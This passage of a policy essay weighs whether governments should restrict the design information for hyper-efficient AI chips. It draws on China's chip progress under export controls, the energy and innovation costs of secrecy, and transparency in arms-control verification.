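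This kind of containment can fail if a foundry doesn't know who its customer is. Epoch estimates that Huawei obtained about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through Sophgo, the design firm whose orders led to the foundry rule described earlier. But only a few large companies run leading fabs, and a government can question, fine and inspect them.

A design that performs well on an old process has no such choke point. SMIC has made 14-nanometre chips since 2019, and many fabs around the world can make 28-nanometre ones. A secret project might also need very few chips. The earlier example of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would need only 290 if each were a hundred times as fast as an H100. A standard wafer has room for about 140 chips of 400 square millimetres, and about 50 of them would work at the yield given above, so the project would need about six wafers. Inspectors could easily miss so few at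 a large fab, which starts tens of thousands a month.

No such chip is known to exist, and the easily manufactured chips built so far, such as IBM's NorthPole, can't train large models. If someone invented one, keeping the design secret would be almost the only way left to control production, though also the least reliable.

### What denial has done to China

The US cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020 and has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. China is therefore the best available test of what such restrictions can achieve.

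Huawei's Ascend 950 performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, a chip from 2022. At 4-bit precision it is 6.75 times slower than Nvidia's B300, and the gap with Nvidia's best chip will grow to about 17.5 times next year if both companies keep to their plans. But if the Ascend costs around $20,000 and the B300 around $40,000, as Epoch assumes, the B300 offers only about 3.4 times as much computation per dollar, and about the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

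Huawei's lower production adds to its disadvantage. Epoch estimates that the Ascend chips Huawei makes this year will be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, describe this as a 25-fold gap and think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei can't even meet demand at home and has shelved its plan to sell AI chips abroad.

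Satellite images also provide evidence of the gap. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They put it at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Their 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

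Horinger looks weaker still because nearly all of its chips are 910Cs, many of which reportedly contain logic from TSMC, so the site is a poor measure of what China can make alone. It also has about 170 megawatts of power capacity for its computers, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, around twice what an H100 server needs per chip. Inefficient chips have made China's computing easier to detect, as supporters of restricting efficient designs would predict.

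China has made its most surprising progress in lithography. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to make immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines at commercial scale in the mid-2030s. These machines are a generation older than EUV and can print 28-nanometre features in one exposure, or 7-nanometre chips with multiple exposures. A month later, ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) relayed a report that a state-backed Shanghai company had started mass production. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that the first five machines had reached customers for testing.

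Five machines under test don't amount to commercial scale, so the forecast could still turn out right. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares China's five machines a year with ASML's 130. In November, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, another toolmaker, said that more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking systems were Chinese (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026), but a system can still be useless without the remaining components.

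EUV is much further away. A Shanghai start-up showed a Chinese EUV light source in October, but it produced only 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's machines needed about 250 watts before chipmakers could use them for mass production. The start-up expects to sell its light source in three to five years. Experts consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade.

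### Two readings of the Chinese record

On one reading, the controls delayed China by several years. *The H20 Problem*, from IFP, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, quotes the head of DeepSeek saying that money was never the problem and "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that importing three million of Nvidia's older H200 chips in a single year would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. If so, going without those imports must hold China back.

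The other reading is that the controls gave China a reason to build a separate supply chain, which may eventually be beyond anyone's influence. Huawei's founder told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies working toward that goal, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Nvidia sold no H20 chips in China in one quarter of 2025, as Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes, and this left more of the market to domestic firms. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running popular models and starting to train new ones.

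A policy can slow a rival for ten years and still make it more independent afterwards. China was also trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, so the controls don't fully explain what its companies have built since.

The amount of computing power Huawei can make with Chinese memory alone is more useful for judging between the two readings than the number of Ascend chips, because so many of those chips contain foreign parts. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's lead on this measure is nearly 200-fold in 2026 and will be about 100-fold in 2028, when Huawei's output would be around a million H100-equivalents. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's share would rise from 1.4% to 3.2%. The second reading would look much stronger if Huawei made five million H100-equivalents with Chinese memory in 2028, and the first would look much stronger if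 the company stayed near one million while its stockpile of foreign parts ran out.

Chinese developers' choices would also show whether the separate supply chain still depended on the controls that encouraged it. If developers kept buying Ascends while Nvidia's chips were freely on sale, it would no longer depend on them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

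The evidence so far suggests that restrictions cause delay, at least until 2030, but it comes from withholding machines, memory and finished chips rather than chip designs. Huawei has plenty of good chip designers, who can read the same papers as everyone else. Nvidia's B300 has about twice as much logic silicon as Huawei's Ascend 950. The remaining difference in speed, a factor of roughly three, comes from denser transistors, higher power, faster clocks and better circuits. Nvidia's secret circuit code might help Huawei close part of that remaining gap, but it wouldn't help with the number of chips, where Nvidia leads by another factor of four.

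### How long each kind of information would stay contained

The estimates below are rough, and they run from the time the first company has the technology working.

| What a government withholds | Plausible delay for a capable rival | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An architectural idea | One to two years, or almost none after publication | Google and Nvidia developed matrix units about two years apart |
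| RTL code | One to two years | A thief still has to adapt the code and manufacture the chip |
| A layout file | One to three years | It fits one foundry's process, so another fab needs a new layout |
| Manufacturing recipes | Three to five years | SMIC reached 7 nanometres three to four years after TSMC |
| Knowledge of how to build lithography machines | Ten to twenty years | China's first immersion machines came about twenty years after ASML's |

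The bottom two rows depend on export controls and scarce suppliers as well as secrecy, so secrecy alone is unlikely to achieve them. The top three assume that the rival has a suitable fab. If it doesn't, the delay depends mainly on how long it takes to get access to one, and hiding the design adds little.

### What a year or two would buy

Other progress limits the value of delaying a chip design's spread. If software keeps improving on trend, the capability that takes 29,000 H100s today in the 10²⁶ FLOP example will take about 9,700 next year, few enough to stay under the 10-megawatt threshold for satellite detection. A chip ten times as efficient would get an evader under that threshold immediately. Withholding it for one year would preserve about a year of satellite detection, but a second year would add almost nothing for a run of this size. *A Framework for the Private Governance of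 Frontier Artificial Intelligence* gives an even less encouraging forecast, in which an expensive AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly twelve months anyway. If a treaty had also stopped research on better algorithms, the second year of delay would be worth as much as the first.

A delay would also be useful only if governments could act during it. They can rewrite a rule quite quickly. For example, the US published its foundry rule about three months after the discovery that prompted it. A year would be enough to change the definition of an AI chip, lower the size at which clusters need monitoring, and add older fabs to the inspection list, but not to put meters inside the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such features would take eighteen months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips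 to have them. A two-year delay might be long enough to develop the meters if work had already begun, but most chips in use would still lack them when the design spread.

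## What would restricting design information cost?

Delaying a chip twice as efficient as today's by one year would waste a modest amount of electricity and deny buyers a lot of cheap computing. Other harms depend more on how governments write the rule. A ban on research or publication would hurt small firms, universities and security researchers most, while a rule limited to manufacturing recipes would affect few of them because foundries already keep those recipes secret.

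### Electricity and the price of computing

The standard official estimates of data-centre electricity come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts consumption at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and expects about 950 TWh in 2030. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, projects that over those five years consumption will triple in AI-focused data centres and rise by 40% in conventional ones. If AI-focused centres used *a* TWh in 2025, then

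3*a* + 1.4 × (485 − *a*) = 950

and *a* is about 170 TWh, or 35% of the total.

Only part of this runs the chips. Servers take about 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, and in an H100 server the AI chips draw about 70% of the power. AI chips therefore used roughly 70 TWh in 2025. If all of them had been twice as efficient, the saving would have been

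Energy saved = AI-chip energy × (1 − 1 ÷ efficiency gain) = 70 × (1 − ½) = 35 TWh

That is about 7% of all data-centre electricity and would cost around $3 billion at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cooler chips also need less air conditioning, so the full saving would be somewhat larger.

However, nobody could replace every chip at once. At current growth rates, a design that took over all new sales would do about a third of the world's AI computing on average during its first year, which reduces the first-year saving to about 12 TWh. A year's delay would also increase energy use in later years, because the less efficient chips installed during that year would use perhaps 20 TWh a year more than necessary until their owners replaced them.

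These figures assume that people would do the same amount of computing either way. In the 1860s the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper power found more uses. Whether this happens with chips depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If a new chip does *g* times as much work for the same price and power, then

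New energy use = old energy use × *g*^(ε − 1)

*Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) collects estimates of this elasticity for rented cloud computers. The table applies them to a chip twice as fast, starting from 70 TWh.

| Elasticity | Source of the estimate | Computing done | Change in electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A recent cloud study | 1.4 times as much | −21 TWh |
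| 0.63 | Low end of another recent study | 1.5 times | −16 TWh |
| 0.94 | High end of the same study | 1.9 times | −3 TWh |
| 1.2 | Amazon's cloud in 2013 | 2.3 times | +10 TWh |

None of these estimates is for AI chips, and demand for AI may respond more strongly to price. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) predicts an elasticity above 1 for running AI models, because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives another reason: a reasoning model can turn extra computation into better answers, so there is no obvious limit to how much computation its users will want.

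Recent data are consistent with this view but don't prove it. The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet energy consumption in AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that coding agents used 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October, while the price for a given quality fell. But the agents also became more capable over those months, and when the paper tried to isolate the effect of price, its estimates were small, some positive and some negative.

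Rebound would be much weaker if a chip used less electricity but was no cheaper to buy per operation. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 with its share of the server and cooling uses about $1,100 of electricity a year, or $5,600 over five years, compared with a purchase price of about $31,000. Halving the electricity bill would cut the cost of computing by only about 8%. Even with an elasticity of 1.2, 31 of the 35 TWh in savings would remain.

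More efficient chips might not save any electricity where power is the bottleneck. A company that has waited years for a 100-megawatt grid connection will probably use all 100 megawatts whichever chips it buys. Chips that are twice as efficient would give it twice as much computing from the same connection, and under a restriction it would lose that extra computing. Getting more work from each chip is also valuable because high-bandwidth memory is in short supply, and the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027.

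The price of chips matters far more than the cost of their electricity. The largest technology companies planned to invest about $700 billion in 2026. If half of that bought AI chips, a design that doubled performance per dollar would have let them buy the same computing for $175 billion less, around sixty times the electricity saving. Much of this would be a transfer between Nvidia and its customers, since Nvidia could charge twice as much for a chip twice as fast and keep the whole benefit. But if the new chip needed no more silicon or memory to make, there would still be a net gain.

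Supporters can reply that a short delay wastes far less energy than a long one. If chip efficiency improves by 40% a year, a one-year delay forgoes a 29% cut in energy use, and a ten-year delay forgoes a 97% cut. Officials could also allow ordinary progress. Suppose they withhold a design that is ten times as efficient but allow one that is twice as efficient. Chips then use 35 TWh instead of 7, so the lost saving is 28 TWh, compared with 63 TWh if officials had frozen efficiency altogether. Under the full MIRI treaty, companies would also want fewer chips, because they could no longer train larger models.

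### What secrecy does to later inventions

The best evidence on compulsory secrecy comes from the Second World War, when the US patent office put secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, about one in 25. The inventions ranged from radar to synthetic rubber. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, uses the fact that the office lifted most of these orders at once, in November 1945, so an application from 1940 might have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months.

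Officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison of secret and open patents would have been misleading. Gross compared each secret patent with others from the same year and technical class. Among firms without wartime research contracts, longer secrecy went with fewer later citations. Relative to open patents of the same age, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940, which had been secret longer. The difference came mainly from citations by inventions filed three or four years later, and then it faded. Secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, but other inventors eventually picked up the ideas.

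Secrecy also changed what firms worked on. Firms with the largest share of secret applications were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among firms with fewer than 20 earlier patents and those without government contracts. Gross can't be certain that these firms stopped inventing, since some may have switched to trade secrets. But if that explained the drop in patenting, large firms should have reacted most, and they reacted least.

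Secrecy also hurt sales, at least for a while. Gross searched the chemical company Du Pont's catalogues for new technical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no clear difference.

The wartime secrecy orders did keep the inventions hidden. Terms from secret patents became much more common in books and other patents only after the government lifted the orders. The programme is therefore evidence for both sides, because it shows that secrecy can hold for a few years but also that it hinders later inventors.

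A second study, *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018), looks at scientists who lost access to foreign research. The First World War split the scientific world into two camps, and Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues for years afterwards. The study found that the share of citations going to recent research from the other camp fell by about 85%. Citations to that camp's pre-war research did not fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists hadn't seen the new work, rather than refused to cite it.

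Iaria and colleagues then compared fields that had depended on foreign research with fields that hadn't. American biochemists had relied heavily on leading research from the other camp, while American biologists had relied more on American research. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Across all fields, losing access to the most-cited 1% of papers reduced output at least twice as much as losing access to the top 3%.

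That last result is a problem for a narrow rule on chips. Restricting only the few most efficient designs would leave most research open, but other engineers would learn most from those designs. But the boycott cut scientists off from whole countries' work in every field, so a rule on one kind of chip should do much less damage than the 30% figure suggests.

Trade secrecy also limits how far either study applies. Chip companies already hide their circuit code and layouts, so a legal duty to hide them would take little away from other inventors. The loss would come mainly from restricting papers on chip architecture. Letting approved firms share restricted designs might reduce it further. Government research contractors could sometimes get permission to share secret inventions, and Gross found no detectable loss of follow-on work for their inventions. A ban on research would go further than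 either wartime policy, because it would leave no finished inventions to release when it ended, whereas thousands became available when the patent office lifted its secrecy orders.

Supporters would answer that slower progress in AI chips is the purpose of the restriction. The loss to weigh against it is therefore slower progress elsewhere. Kashif and colleagues mention one example, brain-inspired vision chips for wearable or implantable health monitors. These chips need very high efficiency but very little total speed, so a rule that exempted chips too slow to be useful for training would spare them. But the same circuit idea might later work in a larger chip, and an official would then have to decide whether the original paper should have been public.

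### Who gains when only approved firms have the best designs

Access control would still allow efficient chips to be made, but the companies licensed to make them could keep most of the benefit. Suppose an hour of computing costs $1 on ordinary chips and one approved firm can supply it for 50 cents. Its competitors can't go below $1, so it can charge 95 cents, win nearly all the customers and keep most of the saving. If several approved firms competed, the price would fall closer to 50 cents. How much customers save would therefore depend heavily on the number of licences, and Nvidia already has most of the market.

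Firms approved to use the design could also gain an advantage in AI itself. Google and OpenAI both design chips and train models, so approval would give them cheaper computing than a rival that has to rent it. A government could require approved firms to license the design at a regulated fee, or to sell computing time to everyone on the same terms. Either would help, but officials would have to set prices in a market that changes every year.

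Small firms would find approval harder to get, because they have fewer lawyers and a shorter record for officials to check. Investors might also hesitate to fund a start-up whose main product could become illegal to sell if it were too efficient. Fixed limits would make these problems worse over time. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that a threshold set at today's frontier for AI models will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Similarly, a limit set at ten times the H100's efficiency would cover only exceptional chips today, but would cover ordinary ones from around 2029.

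A complete ban would not favour approved firms, but it would still protect the current leaders. Start-ups such as Taalas and Lightmatter compete with Nvidia mainly by offering different and more efficient chips. If efficiency could not improve, they would have little to sell, while Nvidia would keep its software, its customers and its access to manufacturing capacity at TSMC.

Universities would have to choose between open teaching and access to the best designs, because a professor could join a cleared project only by accepting limits on which students take part and what they publish. Most academic chips fall far short of the performance that worries proponents, so a high threshold would not restrict them. But a student on the rare project that exceeded it might learn near the end of a doctorate that the thesis could not be made public.

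Compromise is harder for open hardware, because a design is open only if anyone may read, copy and change it. Licensing it only to approved users would make it a closed design. A restriction would do little harm at present. Nvidia published the code of a small AI accelerator in 2017, and Google and the foundry SkyWater released a free process design kit in 2020, but that kit is for a 130-nanometre process, many generations behind the one used for the H100. A narrow rule could exempt nearly everything that open-hardware groups build today, but it would still discourage them from working on the most efficient designs.

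Poorer countries would also lose out, because chips that need little power are most useful where electricity is expensive or unreliable. The IEA estimates that data centres used less than 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity per person in Africa in 2024, compared with about 540 in the United States. A hospital or university that can't supply 26 kilowatts to a cluster of sixteen H100s might manage the 2.6 kilowatts that chips ten times as efficient would need. But the same reduction would also hide an illegal cluster from an electricity company.

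Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries that join the treaty access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. People could then use efficient chips over the internet without having them in their country. This would replace much of the lost benefit, but not for people who have poor connections or don't want a foreign government to be able to switch off their service.

### Finding flaws and checking other countries' chips

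Security researchers often find faults that a chip's designers missed. In January 2018, outside researchers helped reveal Meltdown, a flaw that let programs read protected memory on most Intel processors. They didn't have Intel's circuit code, but they could buy the processors, run experiments on them and read public documents about how such chips work. Keeping a design secret slows this kind of outside research, and keeping the chips themselves inside a few approved data centres could prevent it.

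A lack of public design information already makes it harder to check the security of Nvidia's current chips. Their confidential-computing mode encrypts data so that the company running a data centre can't read it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) finds that the mode's complexity, proprietary parts and lack of public specifications hinder a thorough security check. A legal restriction would require Nvidia to withhold details that it now withholds by commercial choice, and researchers who worked out those details might break the law by publishing them.

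The problem is harder when the user doesn't trust the manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how to check such a system remotely. The main processor and the graphics processor each supply an attestation report, a signed statement of how it is set up, and the graphics processor releases its encryption keys only after both reports pass. A bank that rents the system can accept this check because it probably trusts Nvidia and Intel more than it trusts the data centre.

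A Chinese inspector at a data centre in Texas would have less reason than an American one to trust a chip's report of what it is running. An American company designed the circuit that produces the report, and it could have added a hidden mode that reports a permitted inference job while the chip trains a prohibited model. An American inspector would have the same worry about Huawei's chips. To rule out such a mode, the inspector would want to see the design, then check that the finished chip matches it. A secrecy rule would forbid showing the inspector the design, even though Scher and colleagues make verification a key part of their treaty because they don't expect the parties to trust each other.

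Arms-control researchers have faced this problem with devices that measure nuclear warheads, which have to convince inspectors without revealing the warhead's design. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described one built around a processor from 1975. They chose it partly because its circuits are large enough to inspect and because nobody could have planted a fault in it decades earlier to fool a warhead inspection.

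AI inspectors could use a similar approach, keeping the chip's design secret and placing simple, openly designed monitoring devices on its power supply and network cables. These would show roughly how hard the chip was working and whether it was exchanging the large amounts of data typical of training. They would give weaker evidence than inspecting the chip itself, especially if a very efficient chip could do in one box what now takes a cluster, since there would then be little network traffic to measure.

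Supporters have a fairly good reply on security. A rule could let cleared researchers test restricted chips and let treaty inspectors read the designs under guard. It could also leave the monitoring circuits public while restricting the arithmetic units that make the chip fast. This would still remove the chance that an outsider notices a fault the cleared researchers missed. If the rule covered only manufacturing recipes, most of that chance would remain, because an outsider can look for errors in a circuit without knowing how the foundry makes it.

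### Compliance, foreign researchers and free speech

Officials have to examine many inventions even if they restrict very few. Gross's records for the Second World War include about 8,500 applications that officials made secret and about 19,000 more that they evaluated and cleared, so they examined more than three for each one they restricted. Lifting an order could take two to six months because four agencies had to agree. An official at the time described a natural tendency to "play it safe" and leave orders in force.

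Delays of that length would matter more for chips than they did for wartime patents. OpenAI took nine months to go from the initial design of Jalapeño to a finished layout, so a six-month review would make such a project two-thirds longer. A large company could work on other chips during the review, but a start-up with one product might run out of money.

Foreign researchers would bear much of the burden if a single country imposed the rule. Most full-time graduate students in electrical engineering at American universities are foreign, and any system based on nationality would exclude some of them from the most interesting work. Excluding them could also help the rival country. In 1950 the US revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a leading rocket scientist at Caltech, on suspicion of communist ties. It let him leave for China in 1955, where he led the development of Chinese missiles.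 A treaty between the US and China would reduce this problem by applying the same limits to everyone, but American engineers would then be barred from the work too.

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up some benefits of AI, impose costs on industry, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian government. They think the current race is more dangerous overall. The chip clause would add to the burden on individuals, because people would be interviewed and have their jobs tracked, including many who had never worked on anything prohibited.

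Bans on publication would also face constitutional limits in the United States. American courts apply a strong presumption against stopping someone from publishing, and the Progressive case and the challenges over encryption did not settle whether the government may do so for technical information. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film licensing, the Supreme Court required a censor to go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. A chip law based on that model would need short deadlines and an official who could show a judge why a particular paper was dangerous.

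A government has more freedom to restrict things other than speech. It can refuse to fund a project, make secrecy a condition of seeing classified data, or require a license to manufacture a chip. None of these would stop a professor with private money from publishing an idea. Supporters may accept that limitation, since most researchers need grants or an employer's permission. But vague rules can discourage people from publishing what they legally could. Because Article VIII doesn't specify how large an efficiency improvement must be to count, a cautious university lawyer might tell researchers to withhold work that achieves a 5% gain.

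### What a narrower rule would save

The table compares a research ban with two narrower rules. The middle column assumes that approved firms may build and sell chips with unusually large efficiency gains, while everyone may work freely on ordinary improvements.

| Cost | Ban on efficiency research | Approved firms only, for large jumps | Manufacturing recipes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and cheap computing | High, and rising each year | Low if approved firms compete, otherwise fairly high | Low |
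| Later inventions | High | Moderate | Low |
| Competition | Protects today's leaders | Favours approved firms | Little change from today |
| Security research | Few new chips to test | Needs cleared testers | Low |
| Publication and foreign researchers | High | Moderate | Mostly limited to process engineers |

A time limit would reduce every cost in the first two columns, but only if officials couldn't keep renewing the restriction, as they can with secrecy orders. Routine renewal would be harder if each design were released after two years unless a court agreed to an extension. A two-year limit would also suit architectural ideas, which are likely to stay exclusive only for a short time anyway.

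A rule limited to manufacturing recipes would do little harm to competition, research or free speech, but it would do almost nothing to stop the spread of an efficient chip design that an ordinary fab could make with existing recipes. To stop that, the government would have to restrict the chip's architecture or circuit code, which would do more harm in all three areas.

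## Would openness about progress be safer than secrecy?

Telling governments early what a hyper-efficient chip can do is probably safer than hiding it, because they can then change their thresholds and inspections before it goes on sale. Publishing how to build it is riskier, especially if an ordinary fab could make the chip. But a rival can speed up its own work after learning only the chip's performance, so it matters who is told and when.

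### Reporting what a chip does but not how it works

If a start-up designed a chip that performed ten times as many operations per joule as the best chip on sale, no general US rule would require it to tell anyone. A reporting rule could cover any AI chip at least three times as efficient as the best chip on sale, measured at the same numerical precision. That threshold would exempt ordinary new generations, which often double efficiency.

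| Who reports | What they report | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's designer | Speed at each precision, power, memory bandwidth, manufacturing process, whether it uses HBM, and planned output | A government office, in confidence | Within 30 days of tapeout |
| The foundry | Wafers started and chips shipped | The same office | Every quarter |
| Data-centre operators | Total performance and power of each large cluster | The same office | Before switching the cluster on |
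| The government office | The chip's speed and power only | Treaty partners, then the public | Partners within three months, the public when sales begin |

None of these reports includes circuit code, a layout or a description of the architecture. An independent laboratory could check the main figures by running standard calculations on a few sample chips and measuring the electricity they drew. The designer would take its first figures from simulations, which can be badly wrong, so it would have to update them once it had working chips. Manufacturing usually takes many months after tapeout, so governments might get almost a year's warning.

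The US briefly had a similar rule for clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a 2023 executive order that required cloud providers to report clusters that had fast networking and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or 1,000 chips a hundred times as fast. The reports would have shown how much computing power a company had, but not how its chips worked. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone could find out how many companies would try to cheat.

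Disclosing a chip's performance can also reveal something about how it was achieved. If a rival learned that a very fast chip used no HBM and came from a 28-nanometre fab, it would know where to start looking for the method. The rule above therefore keeps those details inside the government office. Competitors would still learn from the speed and power figures that the goal was reachable, which might be enough to get a similar project funded.

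A reporting rule also can't prove that the reports are complete. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can easily show it has a capability by demonstrating it, but can hardly show that it doesn't. If the US told China that no American company had a hyper-efficient chip, China would still want some way to check.

### Why hidden progress can be dangerous

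In the late 1950s, Soviet secrecy led many American officials to fear that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. President Kennedy sped up American missile production in early 1961 in response to a threat that turned out to be mostly imaginary. That September, satellite photographs helped American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25.

Secret chips could cause similar mistakes. Suppose Chinese analysts find an American site whose AI chips draw 20 megawatts. If the chips are H100s, the site has about 29,000 of them. But if the Americans might secretly have chips ten times as efficient, the site could have the computing power of 290,000 H100s, and a cautious planner would assume the higher figure. An honest report of the chips' performance would let the analysts estimate the site's computing power much more accurately from its electricity use.

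A hidden advance could also be real, and its owner might gain a large lead before other states knew about it. Hendrycks and colleagues think the fear of such a lead could provoke sabotage or attack.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model how much it matters that rivals can see each other. Two firms develop a technology that brings each of them profits but also raises the risk of a disaster that would end profits for both. Early on, each firm gains by continuing whatever the other does. Later, each would rather stop, provided the other stops too. A firm whose rival had already stopped would stop once

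growth rate of its profits from further development ≤ rate of disaster risk

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where this condition holds for two equally advanced firms. If firms learn this slowly, the one that stops first may fall behind, and both may keep racing until there is a disaster. If monitoring is fast enough, both firms always stop eventually, and under some further conditions the bound on how far they go past that point is proportional to the average delay in learning that the other has stopped.

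More transparency doesn't always help in this model. When the firms trust each other only moderately, faster news can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. Partly improving monitoring can therefore make an early stop harder, until monitoring is fast enough to make stopping safe again. But each firm needs to see only whether its rival has stopped, which it can do without learning the rival's methods.

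### What inspectors learn along the way

States often refuse to let rivals check on them, even when they have nothing to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this as a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage. If no level of monitoring does both, the two sides can't make a deal.

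They formalise this with a state that promises not to arm and another that watches it. In each period, a secret arms programme succeeds with probability λ. If it hasn't succeeded yet, the watching state detects it with probability τ. The model assumes that everyone notices a successful programme, so the chance that cheating comes to light in a period is

λ + τ(1 − λ)

The deal holds only if the chance that cheating comes to light, multiplied by the benefits that would be lost if the deal collapsed, exceeds the gain from cheating. Suppose, purely for illustration, that λ is 10% and τ is 20%, so cheating comes to light 28% of the time. If more efficient chips cut τ to 2%, that chance falls to about 12%, and the deal's benefits would have to be about 2.4 times as large to prevent cheating. The problem would be worse for AI if a secret project could stay hidden even after it succeeded.

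Inviting inspectors raises τ, but they may also notice things they weren't invited to inspect. Iraq obstructed weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War partly because Saddam Hussein's government feared that the US would use what inspectors learned to overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited only the largest warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements similarly covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

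Satellites can find today's largest data centres. Hyper-efficient chips would make data centres too small to find this way, so governments would have to rely on inspectors, whom other governments are much less willing to accept than satellites. This is a good reason to slow gains in chip efficiency, and publishing the designs wouldn't solve the problem. Performance reports would help a little and would be fairly safe to share, since a chip's speed and power use reveal almost nothing about how to attack the site that uses it.

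Harack and colleagues think AI agreements could reduce the trade-off by using equipment that reveals little beyond whether a data centre is following the rules. In a later book, Vaynman argues that rivals who expect deception sometimes take a chance on an agreement with intensive verification when political change at home creates uncertainty. A deal between the US and China may therefore depend on political timing as well as technology.

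### Who would benefit from a published design?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Publication helps attackers if they can use the knowledge but couldn't have found it themselves, and it helps defenders if knowing about the problem lets them find a solution and spread it easily.

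Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders, because the company can usually write a fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet. Publishing a blueprint for a uranium enrichment centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better defences against nuclear weapons. The design of a hyper-efficient chip is closer to the centrifuge blueprint. Inspectors would learn something from it about what to look for, but they could learn most of that from the chip's power draw, memory and manufacturing process.

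Attackers gain most from openness when they are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Few actors are in this zone if the chip needs a leading fab. Huawei could probably find the idea itself within a year or two, and a criminal group couldn't get the chip made. If an ordinary fab could make the chip, the zone would include many governments and companies that have money and fab access but no first-rate chip architects.

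Researchers often defend publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as a reason for an individual decision, and say researchers should ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. That weakens one argument for publishing chip designs. But attackers may also discover the idea independently whatever the publication policy, and chip companies have copied or matched each other quickly enough to suggest that this would happen fairly often. Shevlane and Dafoe also leave out military instability and the ordinary benefits of science, so their framework isn't enough to settle the question.

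In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats openness about science and code separately from openness about capabilities and plans. Sharing science and code lets more developers get close to the leader, which then can't pause without losing its lead. Bostrom gives the example of a safety measure that takes six months to build after the AI system is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead could build it and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead could not.

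Openness about capabilities gives governments and the public more time to prepare, though it may also speed up the race. Bostrom is more confident about sharing safety methods and goals. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield similarly argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that openness about plans and actions is critical for trust but that developers should keep some technical information private.

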